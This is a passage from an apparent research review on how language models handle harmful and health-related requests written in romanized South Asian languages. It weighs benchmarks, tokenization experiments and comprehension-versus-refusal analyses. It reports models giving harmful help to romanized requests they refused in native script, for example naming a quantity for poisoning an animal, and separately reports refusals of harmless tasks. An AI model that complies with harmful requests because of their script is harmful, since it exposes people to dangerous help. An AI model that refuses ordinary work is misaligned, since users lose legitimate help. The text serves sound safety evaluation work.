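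RUAB contains no harmless messages, so a model that answered yes to everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4o mini's results therefore don't show that it understands Roman Urdu better than English. It may just flag more messages when the text is unfamiliar. The low scores in English are also hard to interpret. One item in the coercion category reads "A person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama", and answering that this sentence poses no safety risk isn't obviously wrong. The suicidal ideation results are more convincing, since the models did well on those messages in English. However, empty or malformed answers count as failures, and without a version in Urdu script we can't tell how much of the loss in Roman Urdu comes from the Latin letters and how much from the language.

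*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) included Urdu in its native script, but mainly compared it with English. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each classified social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and classified the translations. The label changed after translation for 15.9% of posts with Gemini, the lowest rate, and 31.6% with Qwen, the highest.

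The researchers also calculated a "Missed-in-Urdu" rate, the share of all posts that a model labeled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English. It ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen, with a median of 4.3%. Most label changes were of other kinds. GPT-4o, for example, changed its label for 18.0% of all posts, including the 2.4% it missed in Urdu. For the rest, it either switched between "hateful" and "offensive" or judged the original more strictly than the translation. The Missed-in-Urdu rate isn't comparable to the unsafe-as-safe rate in BanglaShield, because it is a share of all posts, including harmless ones, while BanglaShield's is a share of unsafe prompts only.

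A model's poor translation could also change the label. To check this, Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test on 125 posts with translations from Google Translate and from NLLB-200, an open translation model. They could do this only for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The label changed for 9.6% to 14.4% of these posts with the models' own translations, 12.0% to 15.2% with Google's, and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB-200's. So the models' own translations didn't inflate the rate of label changes much, but a worse translation makes a model look less consistent than it is.

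In this study, every model changed its labels least often on the two Latin-script collections, one of Roman Urdu posts and one that mixed Roman Urdu with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu may share more words and tokens with English than Urdu script does. But the Latin-script posts came from different datasets than the Urdu-script posts, and some datasets contain clearer cases than others. The mixed collection was also originally labeled for emotions, and the researchers converted those labels into labels for harm. Consistent labels can also be wrong, since a model that misses an insult in both the Roman Urdu and the English translation counts as perfectly stable. The researchers call this part of their results suggestive, and it is weak evidence against the decline that Kabir and colleagues measured with identical prompts.

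### When romanization appears to help

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Grok-4, two of Cohere's Command models, three versions of Llama, and smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B and the Indian model Sarvam 1. It used a transliteration program to produce romanized and mixed-script versions of the prompts, then measured how often attempts to override a model's instructions succeeded. The mean success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in Latin letters and 0.488 when the two scripts alternated line by line. If success means that a model did something harmful, romanization made these models much safer.

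The scoring doesn't support that reading. The tasks were harmless and used text from Wikipedia, but the researchers added instructions meant to pressure the model. Each model had to state in JSON, a structured data format, whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and an attack counted as successful if the model complied. The drop from 0.755 to 0.416 therefore means models agreed to fewer harmless tasks when the text was in Latin letters. The models were often unwilling to do harmless tasks in this format even without the added pressure. GPT-4o refused 65.4% of them.

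Formatting errors can also lower the success rate. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted any reply that broke the JSON format as an abstention, to avoid overstating the number of successful attacks. A model that found romanized Odia confusing and returned a garbled reply would then look more robust than one that understood the text and complied. It isn't clear, however, how abstentions enter the rate. Only 18.6% of Sarvam 1's replies to these tasks had a valid format, yet its success rate was 0.959, which is hard to explain unless the calculation leaves out most malformed replies. If it does, the lower rate in Latin letters reflects more refusals of harmless tasks. If it includes them, some of the difference may come from formatting errors. Either way, the lower rate doesn't show that the models became better at recognizing harm.

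The pattern across models also fits poorly with a general gain in safety. With romanization, the success rate fell by 0.636 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.092 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Sarvam 1. Among languages, the drop was largest for Urdu, from 0.800 to 0.369, and smallest for Tamil, from 0.679 to 0.448. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the decline to tokenization difficulties, not greater caution. Kabir and colleagues found the opposite change on requests that really were harmful, so their results are the better guide to how models handle harmful requests in Latin letters.

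## Does token fragmentation explain the gap?

Fragmentation can't explain the gap by itself. Models often do worse on romanized text even though their tokenizers split it into fewer pieces than the native script. Tokenization still matters, because models get worse at ordinary tasks when researchers split the same text differently. No published study seems to have run that experiment on refusals of romanized requests.

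### The explanation as a chain

The fragmentation explanation is that a tokenizer cuts text that was rare in its training data into many short pieces, which carry little meaning, so the model represents the text poorly. The model learned to refuse requests made of more meaningful tokens, so on this account a poor representation of a harmful request doesn't trigger the refusal.

Each step implies a prediction. If rare text is split into more tokens, romanized Bangla should take more tokens than Bangla script in the models that do worse on the romanized form. If short tokens carry little meaning, a model should do worse on ordinary tasks when the same sentence is split more finely. If refusals fail for this reason, they should fail most often on the most finely split requests, including those the model can still translate or summarize.

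### Romanized text often has fewer tokens

The first prediction fails for Bangla. *5-DIALECTS-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla, mostly from social media, and paired each with a romanized version and an English translation. Seven models then translated a sample of the sentences into English from both scripts. The table shows the five models with token counts. The translation scores are for models with no extra training and use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

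| Model | Tokens per character, Bangla script | Tokens per character, Latin letters | Romanized tokens ÷ native tokens | BLEU, Bangla script | BLEU, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-4B | 0.395 | 0.363 | 1.002 | 31.9 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.504 | 0.365 | 0.785 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.065 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.145 | 0.424 | 0.394 | 16.2 | 7.8 |
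| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.250 | 0.397 | 0.338 | 42.5 | 26.9 |

Llama uses 1.25 tokens per character of Bangla script but only about 0.4 per character of Latin script. A romanized Bangla sentence therefore takes about a third as many tokens as the original, yet Llama translates it much worse. If token count determined translation quality, romanization should have improved it.

Comparing the models suggests the same conclusion. Gemma needs about as many tokens in either script, while Llama needs two thirds fewer tokens for romanized text. Yet Gemma lost 10.8 BLEU points with romanization and Llama lost 15.6. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen's scores are close to zero only because 91.4% of its replies to this prompt were unusable. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a model loses fewer BLEU points from romanization when its tokenizer shortens the text.

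These counts don't rule out that the problem lies in how unfamiliar the tokens are, which fertility doesn't measure.

### Some sentences lose more than others

Jawad and colleagues also asked which sentences suffer most from romanization. They first fine-tuned the four open models on about 1,000 examples, separately for each script. For each test sentence they then subtracted the score of the romanized version's translation from that of the native version's, using COMET, a neural network that rates translations. They related this gap to the sentence's token ratio:

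gap = constant + β × (romanized tokens ÷ native tokens)

The coefficient β was positive for all four models, at 7.86 for Gemma, 37.94 for Qwen, 59.34 for Mistral and 60.92 for Llama. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though the evidence is weakest for Gemma (p = 0.035). So sentences lose more when their romanized form needs relatively many tokens.

This result is compatible with the averages because the regression compares sentences with one another, while the averages compare the two scripts. Suppose two sentences each take 100 tokens in Bangla script, but in Latin letters one takes 30 and the other 40. Both are much shorter in Latin letters, but with Llama's coefficient, the expected gap is still about 6 points larger for the second sentence because its ratio is 0.1 higher.

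The coefficients exaggerate the differences between models because the models have different average ratios. When the ratio is higher by a tenth of its average value, the gap is about 0.8 points larger for Gemma, 1.5 for Qwen, 2.1 for Llama and 2.3 for Mistral.

Jawad and colleagues present the regression as part of a "causal decomposition", but it only shows that fragmentation and poor translation occur in the same sentences. A rare dialect verb written in Latin letters usually takes several tokens, and it will also be very rare in that spelling in the model's training data. Either the fragmentation or the rarity could cause the bad translation. Elsewhere, the researchers more cautiously call fragmentation a marker of a damaged mapping between the scripts.

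At least some of the fine-tuned models' scores may also be wrong. Romanization lowered all four models' BLEU scores by exactly 12.0 points, but it lowered their scores on chrF++, a related measure that also counts matching strings of characters, by between 43 and 47 points. Two measures of overlap with the same reference translations should not differ this much. The regression uses neither measure, but it relies on the same fine-tuned models. Its outcome is translation quality, so even a flawless version would not show that fragmentation weakens refusals.

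### Correlations with safety measures

Two studies relate something like fragmentation to a measure closer to safety. In IndicJR, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report correlations of about 0.28 to 0.32 between the share of a prompt in Latin letters and the change in their success rate. For the number of bytes per character, the correlations are about −0.29 to −0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

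0.28² ≈ 0.08 and 0.32² ≈ 0.10

So each measure accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation at most, and about nine tenths comes from elsewhere.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take the correlations as a sign of "tokenization pressures", but neither correlation involves a token count. Latin letters take fewer bytes, so bytes per character fall almost automatically as the Latin share rises, which makes the two correlations nearly the same finding. Their direction is also hard to interpret, because romanization lowered the success rate on average, yet the paper describes the change in that rate as rising with the Latin share. Because the success rate counts agreement to harmless tasks, even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about refusals of harmful ones.

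Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, hypothesize that "tokenizer fertility mediates alignment transfer". They suggest that when a tokenizer fragments a language, the model can't connect its words to what it learned in safety training. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan something harmful, in six open models and 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, then checked which reply the model assigned a higher probability. Mistral 7B assigned the agreeing reply a higher probability 28.0% of the time in languages with plenty of training text, and 57.2% in five languages with hardly any, such as Khmer and Lao.

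Shah and colleagues assume that fertility mediates this effect but don't properly test it. To do so, they would need to check whether the difference between well-covered and poorly covered languages shrinks after controlling for fertility. Instead, they correlate fertility with sycophancy across languages. Their regression includes each language's resource level, family and script, but not its fertility. Poorly covered languages usually have both high fertility and little training text, so a correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

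They nevertheless claim "causal evidence", based on two models that don't fit the pattern. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, were about as sycophantic in languages with moderate resources, such as Hindi and Tamil, as in well-covered ones. Sarvam-M's rates in these two groups were 19.5% and 20.5%, compared with 56.8% in the five least covered languages. Shah and colleagues attribute the similar rates to tokenizers designed for Indian scripts. But the developers say they also gave these models more training in the relevant languages, which could produce the same result.

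Two measurement problems make the correlation harder to trust. Shah and colleagues count words by splitting text at spaces, which inflates fertility for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five least covered languages, because their scripts don't separate words with spaces. Also, a model that chose between the replies at random would score 50%. The six models' rates in the least covered languages range from 35.2% to 57.2%, so much of the increase could be confusion. Chance can't explain everything, since several models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao. The study has no romanized text, so it compares languages and offers only indirect evidence about script.

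### Fewer tokens, worse results

Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) measured fertility directly on romanized text in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*. They fine-tuned three small models on 9,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 more. A higher chrF++ score means a model's answers were closer to the reference answers. Fewer bits per byte means the model assigned the reference answers a higher probability.

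| Model | Tokens per word | chrF++ | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.72 | 29.0 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.94 | 30.5 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.00 | 30.6 | 0.821 |

Gemma's tokenizer splits romanized Nepali the least, but Gemma did worst on both measures. Gemma is also the smallest of the three models and saw the least text in pretraining. Pant and colleagues therefore treat the result as a counterexample to choosing models by fertility (tokens per word) and do not estimate fertility's effect. Their counts also undermine an earlier study's claim that Llama struggled with romanized Nepali because its tokenizer over-fragmented the text. That tokenizer produces fewer tokens per word than those of the Qwen and Mistral models in the same comparison.

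Fertility also depends on the romanization scheme. ITRANS, the scheme Pant and colleagues started from, uses capital letters to distinguish similar Nepali letters. In a separate sample of 1,233 sentences, lowercasing the text reduced fertility by 0.35 to 0.41 tokens per word. The best and worst of four tokenizers differed by only 0.51 tokens per word, so a fertility figure for "romanized Nepali" means little unless the spelling scheme is also given.

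Fragmentation also distorts perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is usually calculated per token, where "total bits" measures how improbable the model found the whole text:

perplexity = 2^(total bits ÷ number of tokens)

Imagine two models that find a 40-byte sentence equally improbable, at 60 bits. One tokenizer cuts it into 12 tokens and the other into 20. The first model's perplexity is 2⁵, or 32, and the second's is 2³, or 8. The second looks four times better only because its tokenizer made more cuts. Pant and colleagues avoid this by dividing by bytes:

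bits per byte = total bits ÷ number of bytes

Both imaginary models score 1.5. This measure works for comparing models on the same text, but not for comparing scripts, because the same word takes more bytes in Devanagari than in Latin letters. Comparing totals for the whole sentence would be fairer. Pant and colleagues mention a benchmark for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, that found far higher per-token perplexity on romanized text than on native script. Some of that difference could arise because the native text was cut into more tokens, each easy to predict.

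### Other causes that vary with fragmentation

Tokenizers usually split a word into many tokens because it is rare in their training data, and such words tend to be rare in the model's training data too. A model could therefore do badly on these words even if the tokenizer kept them whole.

Inconsistent spelling makes this worse. If people write a word in four ways, each spelling appears in the training data only a fraction as often as a standard one would, even if the tokenizer encodes each one as a single token.

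Romanization can also destroy information. Under the lower-case scheme that Pant and colleagues used, the Nepali words पनि ("also") and पानी ("water") both become *pani*. Spellings that merge different words this way made up 13.8% of the running text in their sample. No tokenizer can restore a distinction missing from the letters, so the model has to infer the word from context.

Jawad and colleagues' comparison of spelling schemes suggests that lost information is not the main reason models do worse on romanized Bangla. They conclude that it is, partly because converting the text back to Bangla script recovered almost none of the loss. Their main scheme, Avro, merges several Bangla letters. ITRANS keeps more of them apart with capitals, and ISO 15919 does so with accents and dots. If lost information were the main problem, these two schemes should cause less damage than Avro. The table shows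 how many chrF++ points each model lost in translation compared with Bangla script.

| Model | Avro | ITRANS | ISO 15919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.0 | 14.2 | 12.1 |

GPT-4o-mini lost about three times as much with the more precise schemes. It has probably seen far less Bangla with mid-word capitals or scholarly accents than casually typed Bangla. For this model, unfamiliar spelling seems to matter more than the distinctions that Avro drops. Pant and colleagues found that capitals increase fragmentation, so extra tokens may also contribute, but this comparison can't separate fragmentation from unfamiliarity.

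### Changing only the cuts

An experiment can separate them by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is split into tokens. The invented tokenizer from earlier would normally split *pani* into *pan* and *i*, but its vocabulary also allows *pa*, *n*, *i* or four single letters. All of these spell the same word, so its frequency in the training data and the information in its letters stay the same. If the model's answer changes, the different split caused the change.

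Researchers have done this for ordinary tasks. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks in English, and performance generally declined as the tokens became shorter. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks, including reading comprehension and school mathematics. They split each prompt at random into valid tokens, and separately into single characters. The table gives the average loss relative to each model's score with standard tokenization.

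| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

This is good evidence for the second step in the chain, that the way text is cut affects how well a model handles it. To rule out sequence length as the explanation, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only alternative cuts that gave almost the same number of tokens as usual. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters even when their number barely changes.

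The experiment shows that unfamiliar cuts do harm, but not that consistently fine cuts harm a language. A model trained on finely cut Bangla has seen those pieces many times, whereas it had hardly ever seen the random cuts. Unfamiliar cuts may be the better comparison for informal romanization, where a new spelling can produce a token sequence the model has rarely seen. But Ghosh and Jyothi tested no romanized text. They also left Bangla, Marathi, Nepali and six other languages out of the main analysis, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters and leaves little room for alternatives.

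Splitting a string into several tokens also affects models that have trained on the string split that way. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compares strings that narrowly made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that narrowly missed. The two groups should be otherwise similar, which largely removes the effect of frequency. Models gave significantly more probability to strings that were single tokens, and the difference grew during training. Most of the models were small and trained only in English, so the size of the effect in a large multilingual model is unknown.

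*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. The models answered simple questions in five languages, both in standard form and with changes that native speakers had made to imitate real typing. One group of changes included romanization, such as Chinese in pinyin and Farsi in Latin letters, and text typed on a foreign keyboard. These changes lowered accuracy by 23% with the most robust tokenizer and by 36% with the least robust. Across the whole test, neither fertility nor vocabulary size explained the differences between tokenizers.

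The tokenizer therefore makes a difference, but all 14 models still showed a substantial loss. At least part of that loss must come from something the models share. One candidate is their training data, since Altıntaş and colleagues note that pinyin is rare in such data.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports 25 comparisons, each changing only one tokenizer setting. The largest effect came from building the tokenizer on English text alone, which made models worse at predicting text on average across 31 languages. However, every model trained on the same number of tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text more finely produces more tokens from the same text, so its model may have learned from less text. This difference could explain some of the worse performance attributed to poor tokenization.

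None of these experiments measures refusal. The models in *TokSuite* had no safety training, and Ghosh and Jyothi used harmless tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work in English showing that segmentation alone can weaken refusals, but those segmentations were chosen to have that effect, so they don't show how ordinary differences between scripts affect refusals.

To test the last step, researchers could take harmful and harmless romanized prompts like those in BanglaShield, split each into the same number of tokens in several different ways, and measure separately whether the model understands the prompt and whether it refuses. If unfamiliar splits made refusals rarer without reducing understanding, that would directly support the fragmentation explanation. If refusals and understanding declined together, the tokens would matter mainly because they make the text harder to understand.

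## Does the model fail to understand, or understand and fail to refuse?

Both failures occur, sometimes on the same benchmark. Of the six models that Kabir and colleagues tested in Bangla, two seem to have misunderstood many romanized requests. The other four apparently understood about as well as before but refused less often.

The two failures need different remedies. A model that can't understand romanized Bangla needs more of it in its training data, or a program that first converts the text to a script the model handles better. Training this model to refuse more romanized requests would be risky, because if it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, it may learn to refuse both. If a model understands a harmful request and helps anyway, more romanized text in pretraining probably won't fix the problem, and its safety training has to cover the written form that people use.

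### Four combinations

Crossing understanding with refusal gives four possible outcomes for a harmful request.

| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model understands | Intended behavior | Harmful help |
| Model does not understand | Refusal for some other reason, such as a familiar keyword or strange-looking text | Confused, generic or irrelevant answer |

A model that doesn't understand a request can't refuse it for the right reason, and ordinarily it can't give useful harmful help either. Losing comprehension can therefore lower the harmful compliance rate and look like an improvement in safety. If we assume that a model never helps with a request it has misunderstood, then

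harmful compliance rate = share of requests understood × share of understood requests that the model helps with

Suppose a model understands every request in native script and complies with 32% of them, but complies with only 17.8% of requests in Latin letters. It may understand 56% of the romanized requests and refuse those as reliably as before (0.56 × 32% ≈ 17.8%). It may also understand only 40% of them and comply with 44.5% of those (0.40 × 44.5% = 17.8%), which would mean its refusals have weakened even though its overall compliance rate has almost halved. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs to measure understanding separately from compliance.

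### Two groups of models in one average

The 32% and 17.8% are Command A+'s actual rates in BanglaShield. The average over all six models hardly changed with romanization, but only because two large decreases offset four smaller increases.

The offensive prompts call for a useful answer rather than a refusal. They provide a rough check on understanding, because a model that can't read a prompt will struggle to answer it. The table shows both measures as percentages.

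| Model | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, Latin letters | Appropriate answers to offensive prompts, Bangla script | Appropriate answers to offensive prompts, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 25.2 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 | 32.8 |
| *Mean of these two* | 35.9 | 19.9 | 73.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
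| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 41.1 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 53.0 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| *Mean of these four* | 35.8 | 41.1 | 80.7 | 80.5 |

Command A+ and TigerLLM helped with far fewer harmful requests in Latin letters, but they also stopped giving sensible answers to most of the offensive prompts. Judged by compliance alone, they would be the two safest models there.

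Gemma, Llama, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku answered offensive prompts as well as before, yet all four complied with more harmful requests. GPT-4.1 mini's increase of 8.8 points amounts to about 91 of the 1,037 harmful and severe requests. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini refused a question about poisoning an animal when it was written in Bangla script or in code-mixed form, but answered the romanized version with a specific quantity. It could hardly have given that answer without understanding the question.

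The compliance figures are shaky because the judging models often disagreed about them. The judges sometimes marked a response as compliant while rating its help at zero, and only between 5% and 22% of the responses gave material or directly usable help. But the share of appropriate responses, which is the more reliable measure, shows the same split. Across the four models, weighted by the number of prompts, that share fell from 79.6% to 69.8% for harmful and severe requests and stayed level for offensive prompts.

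If these four models had stopped understanding romanized Bangla, both figures should have fallen. But a polite, general reply may pass as a useful answer to an insulting prompt, so a model could do well on offensive prompts while only partly understanding them.

### Sorting health messages

Khullar and colleagues tested comprehension more directly, using health questions instead of harmful requests. They had eight models label the WhatsApp messages described earlier as "emergency", "non-emergency" or, if a message was too vague to judge, "insufficient information". They gave the models a list of emergency symptoms from medical experts and told them to choose "emergency" when unsure between that and "insufficient information". People had also labeled every message. On 200 messages labeled twice, the labelers agreed about as often in Latin letters (87.1%) as in native script (87.9%), so human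 readers don't seem to have found the romanized messages harder.

Khullar and colleagues scored the models with weighted F1, which rewards a model for finding the messages that deserve each label and for not giving that label to others. The five strongest models lost between 1 and 8 points on average when messages were romanized. Even the Indian model Sarvam-M lost nearly 7. The gap reached 24 points for some combinations of model and language, and the largest losses were usually in Nepali. Most models scored about as well in native script as in English, so the languages themselves don't explain these losses.

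However, different people wrote in Latin letters and in native script, and they may have asked about different things. Khullar and colleagues therefore built a second test from 453 prompts in HealthBench, a set of health conversations, that physicians had sorted by urgency. GPT-4o translated each prompt into Nepali and the five Indian languages, in both native script and Latin letters. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. Because a model did the romanizing, this result mostly concerns script rather than informal spelling.

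On the real messages, the models' errors shifted toward "insufficient information". The table averages the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3, given as percentages of the messages with each correct label.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
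| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |

The models caught almost as many emergencies in Latin letters as in native script, and they were less likely to make the most dangerous error, labeling an emergency "non-emergency". Performance fell mostly on routine questions. The share of these that models labeled too vague to judge nearly doubled, from 12.8% to 25.2%.

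Models can label a message "insufficient information" because it is short, even when they can read it. They gave this label to 20.2% of routine questions in English, which they can certainly read. GPT-4o also gave it to the expectant mother's question about what she should or should not do in the eighth month, although its explanation correctly described a general question about what to do or avoid. A similar question in Marathi script and a request for "8month pregnancy tips" in English were both classified as non-emergencies.

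Romanization also made the labels less stable. The four models all agreed on 66.5% of the native-script messages and 56.8% of the romanized ones. Another model, Qwen3-32B, changed its label more often on romanized messages when the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

### Errors with and without comprehension

Khullar and colleagues used Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, to separate misreading from bad judgment. They used GPT-5.1 to check whether each trace captured the main medical content of the original message, regardless of the final label. An error counts as a comprehension failure if the trace gets the message wrong, and as a classification failure if the trace gets it right but the label is wrong.

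The table shows how many romanized messages the model mislabeled and what share of those it had understood. The last column gives the change in weighted F1 from native script to Latin letters, using only HealthBench prompts that the model understood in both scripts.

| Language | Errors, real messages | Understood | Errors, HealthBench | Understood | Change in F1 when both versions understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
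| Hindi | 234 | 72.6% | 122 | 91.8% | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 73 | 46.6% | 128 | 82.0% | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 62 | 38.7% | 167 | 66.5% | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 32 | 34.4% | 156 | 61.5% | −4.7 |
| Kannada | 103 | 19.4% | 177 | 30.5% | −11.2 |
| Telugu | 153 | 26.1% | 191 | 30.9% | −1.0 |

The model usually understood the messages it mislabeled in Hindi, but usually didn't understand those it mislabeled in Kannada and Telugu. Across all six languages, it understood about 46% of the real messages it mislabeled and 57% of the HealthBench messages it mislabeled.

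These shares cover all errors on romanized text, including those that romanization didn't cause. Triage is difficult, and the model would have mislabeled many of the same messages in native script. For example, Qwen3-32B understood 91.8% of the romanized Hindi HealthBench prompts that it mislabeled, but on prompts it understood in both scripts, its score was only 2.0 points lower in Latin letters. Most of those errors probably had little to do with script.

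The comparison of prompts that the model understood in both scripts is therefore more informative. It covers 1,527 pairs, after Khullar and colleagues excluded the prompts that HealthBench marks as hard. The model scored 74.8 in native script, almost the same as its English score of 74.7, and 70.9 in Latin letters. Comprehension, as the judge measured it, doesn't explain this gap of 3.8 points.

That is close to the surface-form hypothesis's prediction for refusals, that a model reads the same message correctly in both scripts but makes a worse decision in one of them. The gap is modest, and the figures for single languages are unstable. Kannada's gap of 11.2 points corresponds to roughly 16 of 145 prompts, while Telugu had similar rates of misunderstanding and a gap of only 1.0 point. In a separate experiment with other models, converting romanized messages back to native script removed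 most of the overall gap, which is consistent with the written form being responsible.

### What a reasoning trace can show

The reliability of the 3.8-point figure depends on how accurately GPT-5.1 judged the traces. It agreed with human checkers 85.8% of the time overall and 75% for Nepali. Its instructions also allowed it to pass traces with minor distortions or missing details if the clinical picture was right. Such details may sometimes determine whether a case looks urgent. If they do, part of the remaining gap still comes from a loss of comprehension.

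In at least one example, the model's reasoning trace missed nothing important. A HealthBench user reports fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery. Given the romanized Hindi version, Qwen3-32B identified the surgery, pain and fever in its trace and noted that they could indicate an infection. It then chose "conditionally emergent" when the correct label was "emergent". Because the researchers ran the model with some randomness, a single example like this could be due to chance.

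Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, detected misunderstanding without reading the trace. They placed a correct English translation of each problem at the start of the model's reasoning. If the model then solved a problem it had previously got wrong, they counted the earlier failure as a misunderstanding. The translation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of relatively easy math problems in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0%.

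They then asked GPT-4.1 mini to spot the misunderstandings from the original traces. Its balanced accuracy was 71.7% for Qwen3-4B and only 51.9% for gpt-oss-20b, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 85.5% for Qwen3-4B and 75.4% for gpt-oss-20b. Some misunderstandings are evidently hard to detect from the text, at least for a model like GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1 is a stronger model and had an easier question, so it may well have missed fewer, but Kang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat a plausible trace as proof of understanding.

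The final answer can reveal even less. In an example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), a model's trace includes doubts about the wording of a Swahili question and several possible interpretations. The final answer is wrong and shows no sign of that doubt.

If the model garbles a message in its trace, that is good evidence that it misunderstood the message. If it restates the message correctly, it could extract at least that much of the meaning, but it may still have based its decision on something else.

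### Recognizing harm and helping anyway

Nawal and colleagues tested whether models understood harmful requests by giving them each request on its own, with no web tool, and asking for a one-sentence English summary and a label of harmful or safe. The four commercial models summarized 97.8% of the Hindi requests correctly. They labeled 88.7% of the Hindi requests harmful, nearly the same as in English (90.5%).

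When the models acted as agents, this recognition protected them better in some languages than in others. The table shows what the commercial models did after fetching the web page that came with a request. The figures for refusals and failed answers are estimates from an automated audit.

| Outcome after fetching the page | English | Mean of Chinese and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 46.5% | 67.2% |
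| Refusal | 47.9% | 28.2% |
| Failed answer | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Comprehension was almost perfect in all three languages and failed answers stayed equally rare, so misunderstanding can't explain the loss of refusals. The models fetched pages for somewhat different requests in each language, but harmful answers still rose by 22.2 points in Chinese and 19.4 in Hindi on the requests they accepted in both languages being compared.

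Small open models often failed to understand the requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly summarized an average of only 32.0% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Their harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in these languages because unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals hardly changed (25.7% to 24.1%).

The small models' results also suggest that a model can sometimes help with a request it doesn't understand. When requests to reproduce copyrighted text are excluded, these models gave harmful answers to 53.7% of the requests they failed to summarize. The web page in this experiment already contained harmful help in English, so a model could probably pass it on without understanding the request. Some models may also have understood more during the task than in the summary test, which was a separate run. Either way, poor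 comprehension is an unreliable safeguard for an agent with web access.

These results all compare languages. The summary test used each language's usual script, so it can't show why the same commercial models fetched many more pages for requests in ITRANS and pinyin.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues more generally that models can recognize a harmful prompt without refusing it, again by comparing languages. Three open models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six with little text online, such as Khmer and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in those six languages. These rates can't show whether the models understood the prompts, because a confused answer also counts as a failure to refuse. The paper bases its argument on the models' internal activations,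 which still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of these languages.

### Writing in Latin letters

A model may understand a request and still be unable to write a decent answer in romanized text. Sharma and colleagues gave four models 142 English questions with their answers and asked for versions in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Because the source text was in English, any failures were mainly in writing the romanized text.

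Some failures were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash used non-Latin characters, mostly native script, in 24 of its 142 Telugu answers. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English answer unchanged in 19 of 142 cases for Kannada and 16 for Telugu. These English copies received the maximum of 1.0 on the main automatic score, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to the English original. Qwen's genuine attempts at romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. To correct for this, Sharma and colleagues gave unusable answers a score of zero.

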